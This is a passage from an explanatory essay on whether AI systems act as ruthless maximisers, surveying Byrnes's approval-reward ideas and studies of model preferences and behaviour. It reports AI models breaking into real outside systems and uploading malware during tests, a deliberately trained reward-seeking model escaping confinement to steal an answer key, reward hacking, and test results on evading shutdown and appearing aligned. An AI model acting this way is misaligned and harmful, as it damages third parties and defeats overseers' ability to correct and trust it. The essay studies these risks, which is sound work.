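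In his 2026 notes, he breaks the task into parts. The machine needs concepts of human feelings that its reward function can detect. It must use those concepts when it deals with people, and the resulting thoughts must trigger rewards. For the first part, he leans towards letting the machine learn about feelings by watching people, after which programmers would look inside it and label the relevant concepts. Mistakes at this stage could lead the machine to care about people as little as most people care about bacteria, or to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

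### Whose approval, and of what?

Approval Reward protects people only if the agent values their approval. A reader of Byrnes's post observed that birds have preferences, but nobody chooses lunch to please them. A superhuman AI might likewise ignore human opinion and care only about the opinion of other AIs.

Another reader reported changing whose approval they sought. They had been "pathologically selfless" until they replaced their imagined judge with a fictional character of their own choosing. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people they loved barely affected them. This is one person's account of their own mind, but an AI that could edit itself might make the same change far more thoroughly. Byrnes thinks designers would have some control at the start, since they could use software that recognises particular people to determine whose approval the machine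 values, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

Even the right judges may approve of terrible things. Byrnes argues that societies work because almost everyone takes pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them. Laws and institutions are not enough, which is why a good constitution doesn't quickly transform a corrupt country. *Alignment is social* (2025) similarly treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. But Byrnes also says that up to about 99% of people may proudly adopt a norm "no matter what the norm is", so the drive that keeps judges honest can also make people proud to enforce slavery.

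The same weakness affects the hedonium case. Some people earn to give, which means they take a highly paid job to donate the money. Outsiders often suspect them of really wanting the salary and status, but Byrnes thinks the practice spread because a community formed that admired it. Approval can thus reward people for following a calculation wherever it leads, and an AI that idolised committed total utilitarians might take pride in producing hedonium. An AI would instead have a reason to avoid both paperclips and hedonium if the people around it were horrified by them.

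### Would pride survive great power?

An AI that ruthlessly sought admiration would be no better than one that ruthlessly made paperclips. It could brainwash people, then alter their brains so that they admired it more than any human has ever admired anything. Byrnes therefore needs the AI to want to deserve approval, and not only to receive it. A commenter recalled that Adam Smith made this distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where people want both to be praised and to be worthy of praise.

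In an imaginary dialogue in the 2026 notes, Byrnes asks whether the wish to be worthy depends on the chance of being exposed. His pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so imagining exposure would not restrain it. His optimist replies that Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, so he must fear failing to be honest and correct. The optimist adds that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way, though his evidence is mostly introspection and he has never had such power.

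Sympathy may also slowly override pride. An AI that wanted hedonium but respected social norms might gradually change the norms until people accepted hedonium. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith likewise acknowledges the worry that an agent with long-term aims will find a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid. He doesn't think the scruples need to resemble human ones, so long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to do harm.

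Byrnes's optimist answers that an AI proud of its good influence would notice the drift and disapprove of it. The optimist adds that extremely strong sympathy leads to hedonium and extremely weak sympathy does nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without leading the AI to take over. Byrnes's pessimist calls this less than airtight, and the earlier example of the two goods shows why. The agent's score in that example was linear, so a tiny change in the weights moved everything from one good to the other, with no useful range in between. In the Zoe example, the change comes when sympathy doubles, but nobody knows how strong sympathy would have to be to cause it in a real machine.

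### Where the 2026 notes end up

Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI. A machine that started out wanting to please a particular person could easily learn that seeming honest earns the same approval as being honest. One that hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

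Byrnes tentatively recommends a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a machine that learns much as the human brain does. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, then tell people what it had found, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He rejects a machine that takes pride in being helpful, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps telling them they are wrong. He also considers a machine that would solve the problem by itself, but any error in its values would then shape the whole future. He expects even his favourite plan to fail, but says the alternatives look worse.

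Byrnes is pessimistic partly because of a dilemma about when the machine's feelings should stop changing. If people keep correcting its sense of what is honest or good, it will eventually find mistakes in their corrections and learn to exploit them. If they stop, its old reactions may no longer fit the world as it discovers new things. Byrnes leans towards continuing the corrections, since human societies already live with that risk. He next plans to study how inborn differences in people's drives lead some to care about the truth and others to say whatever their listeners want to hear.

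## Do today's AI systems behave like maximisers?

Byrnes worries about machines that nobody has built yet. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which learn first to predict human writing and then to earn rewards for good answers and completed tasks. Such a system could resemble a maximiser by having consistent preferences, by pushing a single quantity to extremes, or by pursuing its tasks regardless of side effects. It could also have only one of these traits. For example, someone with perfectly consistent preferences may want a moderate amount of everything, and a driver who speeds to a meeting ignores the danger to others without maximising anything.

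### Do models have consistent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. It used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose between two events at a time, then choose again with their order reversed.

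To turn these choices into utilities, they treated the utility of each event as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ converts a gap in utility into the probability that the language model picks x. That probability is 50% when there is no gap and about 84% when x's utility is higher by the combined spread of the two curves.

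The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the job candidate's, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always name it.

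Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. The figure comes from fitting a curve for each country, where N is the number of lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. When the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is small, and a slight bias produces an enormous exchange rate. With a at 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in b makes one life in one country worth about ten in the other.

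The bias may come from how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares a scale that forces GPT-4o to favour one group of people with a scale that has a neutral midpoint. With the midpoint, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally, regardless of nationality. Even if the fitted curves are taken at face value, they differ from the paperclip maximiser's straight line, because each further life adds less utility than the one before.

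### One set of preferences or several?

Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one underlying ranking and its inconsistencies are random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this kind of prediction on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they are, and pairs of people by which one a runaway car should hit.

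The models broke the rule far more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses one of these three at random each time it answers:

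| Ranking | First to sacrifice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Athlete | Executive | Old woman |
| 2 | Executive | Old woman | Athlete |
| 3 | Old woman | Athlete | Executive |

The athlete ranks above the executive in two out of three rankings, the executive above the old woman in two, and the old woman above the athlete in two. The model's usual answers therefore form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. Majority votes can form cycles for the same reason.

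The estimated number of rankings varied widely. One ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, but its answers for the jokes took about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took nearly five, more than the two or three that fitted answers from a crowd of people. However, tests on artificial data showed that the method becomes less reliable at around five rankings.

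These results are compatible with the finding in *Utility Engineering* that cycles are rare. In the example above, a model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without forming a cycle. The largest models in the earlier study may also be more consistent than the fairly small ones Chawla and colleagues used.

Wording also affects the preferences models express. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how often 30 models prefer a long-term reward to a short-term one in eight differently framed scenarios. Some models' rates shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce models' average judgements of items with prices attached, and concludes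 that the judgements are inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models make coherent trade-offs between risk and return, but treats this as separate from the ability to ignore economically irrelevant features.

### Do models work for what they prefer?

A paperclip maximiser would write the best essay it could if a good essay would pay for a paperclip factory. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this kind of effort in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering*, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

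Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, in which one promised an outcome the model ranked high and the other promised an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

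| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for special effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since an appeal for effort improved it. They also did not ignore the promised outcomes, since harmful ones made the work worse. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or training may have taught them to do poor work for plainly harmful causes without giving them wider goals. In either case, ranking outcomes consistently did not make the models try to bring about the ones they ranked highest.

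### Would they sacrifice one person for many?

Researchers have also tested whether models share the maximising altruist's willingness to harm people for the greater good. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarianism. Five of the original statements concern impartial beneficence, such as giving away money one doesn't need, and four concern instrumental harm, or hurting some people to benefit others more. Only the second part leads towards hedonium, because a machine could agree that everyone's welfare counts equally and still refuse to kill anyone.

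*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Commercial models and the larger open ones gave answers fairly close to those of humans, and favoured people over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. These answers are weak evidence of utilitarianism, because most people who reject it would also steer towards the smaller group if someone had to die. A better test would ask models whether to kill people who were in no danger in order to increase total welfare very slightly.

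Working in groups may make models more utilitarian. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) finds that, when answering dilemmas, groups of models accept harming someone for a greater good more readily than single models do. Companies increasingly use models in teams, so tests on single models could underestimate how readily they accept such harm.

These answers may not reveal a settled moral view. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined to choose, saying they had no moral preferences, and answered only when the researchers insisted. A model's answer under pressure may be a poor guide to what it would do unprompted, as with the answers about the value of Japanese lives.

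### Do models push one quantity to extremes?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested behaviour directly by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text-based tasks. The tasks were based on the fact that living things need enough food and warmth but not too much, and usually want some of several goods instead of a vast amount of one. Each model attempted every task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After each step, it saw the current quantities and its reward.

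The models mostly succeeded at the easiest task, which was to keep one quantity near a target. When they had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, one took too much and the other too little. They did much worse at keeping two independent quantities near their targets. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini still had both quantities near their targets after 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, one quantity was already about 300 units above its target by step 30. The model then added larger and larger amounts, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 units too high.

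The last task resembles the earlier problem of dividing 100 units between two goods. The model could harvest up to ten units at each step, and each good gave diminishing rewards, so balancing the two was best. The table shows one attempt by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Step | Harvest of A and B | Total of A | Total of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 6 | 123 | 137 |
| 7 | 8 and 2 | 149 | 151 |
| 11 | 10 and 0 | 186 | 154 |
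| 100 | 10 and 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

The model ended up with much more of one good than the other, which a maximiser would have avoided. If the value of the two totals is the sum of their square roots, as in the earlier example, the final totals are worth about 45, whereas an even division of the same 1,230 units would be worth about 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent drove the omitted good to its minimum because its score kept rising as it did so, but the model in BioBlue neglected one good even though the score covered both.

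Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta consider several explanations in a longer account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. Models may fall back on maximising when they are confused, because reinforcement learning usually assumes that more is better. Developers may have trained them on rewards that simply add up different goals, which makes extremes acceptable. Or a model may predict its next action from its recent ones, so that a few lopsided harvests lead to many more. This last explanation, which would make the behaviour a runaway habit rather than the pursuit of a goal, fits the table well and also accounts for the pointless repeating patterns in other attempts.

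Telling the models to balance the two goods helped considerably but did not eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples instead of overall failure rates, and some attempts succeeded throughout. Both models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies how agents gradually depart from their assigned goal during a long task, a related weakness that a paperclip maximiser would do everything it could to prevent.

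*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced *InstrumentalEval*, a test for instrumental convergence. The test presents a model with written scenarios, and a second model decides whether each response shows instrumental convergence. A later re-implementation used GPT-4o for both roles and found it in 53.9% of responses. The table compares the re-implementation's results with those of the original code, also run on GPT-4o.

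| Type of scenario | Re-implementation | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 95% | 100% |
| Running multiple copies of itself | 85% | 77% |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 55% | 46% |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 36% | 64% |
| Hacking computer systems | 10% | 0% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 0% | 9% |

The shutdown figures are striking, but they come from written answers to prompts that the designers chose to bring out this behaviour. The fourth row also shows how much results can change between two versions of the same test. Most importantly, even if an agent did tend to avoid shutdown, that would not show what it wanted to survive for, or whether it wanted an unlimited amount of anything.

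### Do models pursue tasks regardless of side effects?

The best evidence that models can be ruthless comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information and was told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

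Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, although it carried on in most replays.

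Anthropic attributes this behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

An agent that cares only about its task has no reason to spare other people's computers, just as an agent with an incomplete proxy has no reason to spare a good the proxy omits. But a reckless agent can stop once it has found the hidden information, whereas a maximiser would keep checking that it had found the right information, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. A maximiser would also have reasons to acquire more computers, hide its tracks and prevent anyone from switching it off. Anthropic found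 no attempts to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to abandon the task.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Whether a model was reckless or maximising matters little to the owner of a system it damaged, but matters more for predicting what a stronger model would do. A reckless agent becomes less dangerous when given safer tasks, while a maximiser with enough power would be dangerous even if its task were making paperclips.

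### Models that seek reward

Anthropic has also trained a badly behaved model on purpose. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company used reinforcement learning on many tasks that a model could cheat on, and that in simulated tests the resulting model escaped its confinement and attacked other systems to steal an answer key.

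A model that seeks reward is closer to a maximiser than one that is merely reckless, because it is trying to raise a score. OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms an idea of what is grading it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. During training, versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

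Reward-seeking can take several forms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between an AI that wants a high reward for its current task, one that wants training to reinforce each of its actions, and one that wants people to deploy it whether or not it earns a reward. The first might care little about what happens after the task ends, much like an agent that must make its paperclips by midnight. The third would have a reason to plan much further ahead.

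Some results do not fit the view that models simply maximise reward. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes an earlier Anthropic study of a model that learned to cheat for reward and then also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. One effective remedy was to describe cheating as acceptable during training. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. That description would make no difference to a pure reward-maximiser. The wider misbehaviour seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the character the model was playing, as one might expect of a system trained on human writing.

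### Will more capable systems be ruthless?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless but still expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. He points out that nobody founds a successful company or invents a new science by acting at random. If an AI can do such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

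One explanation is imitation. A system that learns to predict what skilled people would do can do the same things, and it will not be ruthless by default, because most people aren't. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way. The other explanation is what he calls consequentialism, where the system has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work like this, and Byrnes expects them to produce ruthless agents by default, such as a robot that lies whenever it is unlikely to be caught.

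He concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless whichever way developers reach it, unless someone finds a new technique to prevent this. In his view, language models that continue to rely on imitation will never go far beyond human knowledge and will be overtaken by some other kind of AI, and developers could only take language models that far by adding consequentialism.

Byrnes explains why imitation has a limit by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, selection by results would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

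A commenter objected that humans also choose ideas by results, yet social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might acquire both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to train language models. This weakens Byrnes's claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation, but if he is right about reinforcement learning, it also makes the danger more immediate.

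Others deny that training produces an agent that optimises its training objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but gave them aims of their own. By evolution's standard, people who pursue those aims can do very badly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a more general argument. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

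total gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent every possible solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations in which the model will be used. For example, a system that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may rely on the leaves in the background and fail when the background has no leaves. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best available settings. None of these errors can be negative and in practice none is zero, so a trained model almost certainly doesn't satisfy its objective perfectly.

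This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will want exactly what its developers rewarded, but it doesn't show that the AI will be harmless. The gap between the two could be too small to matter, as it is for a chess program that plays imperfectly and still beats everyone. Or it could be disastrous, like the single wrong value that led the railway agent to crash the trains. Maier and colleagues are pessimistic, and want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would turn such errors into a disaster.

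The same objection doesn't necessarily refute Byrnes's argument, because an agent doesn't have to maximise its reward, or any other single quantity, to be ruthless. It could have a hundred different goals and pursue them clumsily, and people would still be in danger if their survival was not among them.

The evidence from training is mixed so far. Anthropic's experiment with a deliberately trained model suggests that reinforcement learning can make a language model ruthless when the tasks reward cheating. But when Anthropic searched its ordinary training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and the biased reasoning did not increase as reinforcement learning went on. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. Byrnes's worry about lying applies here too, since a model could learn to avoid biased reasoning only where a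 grader would notice it.
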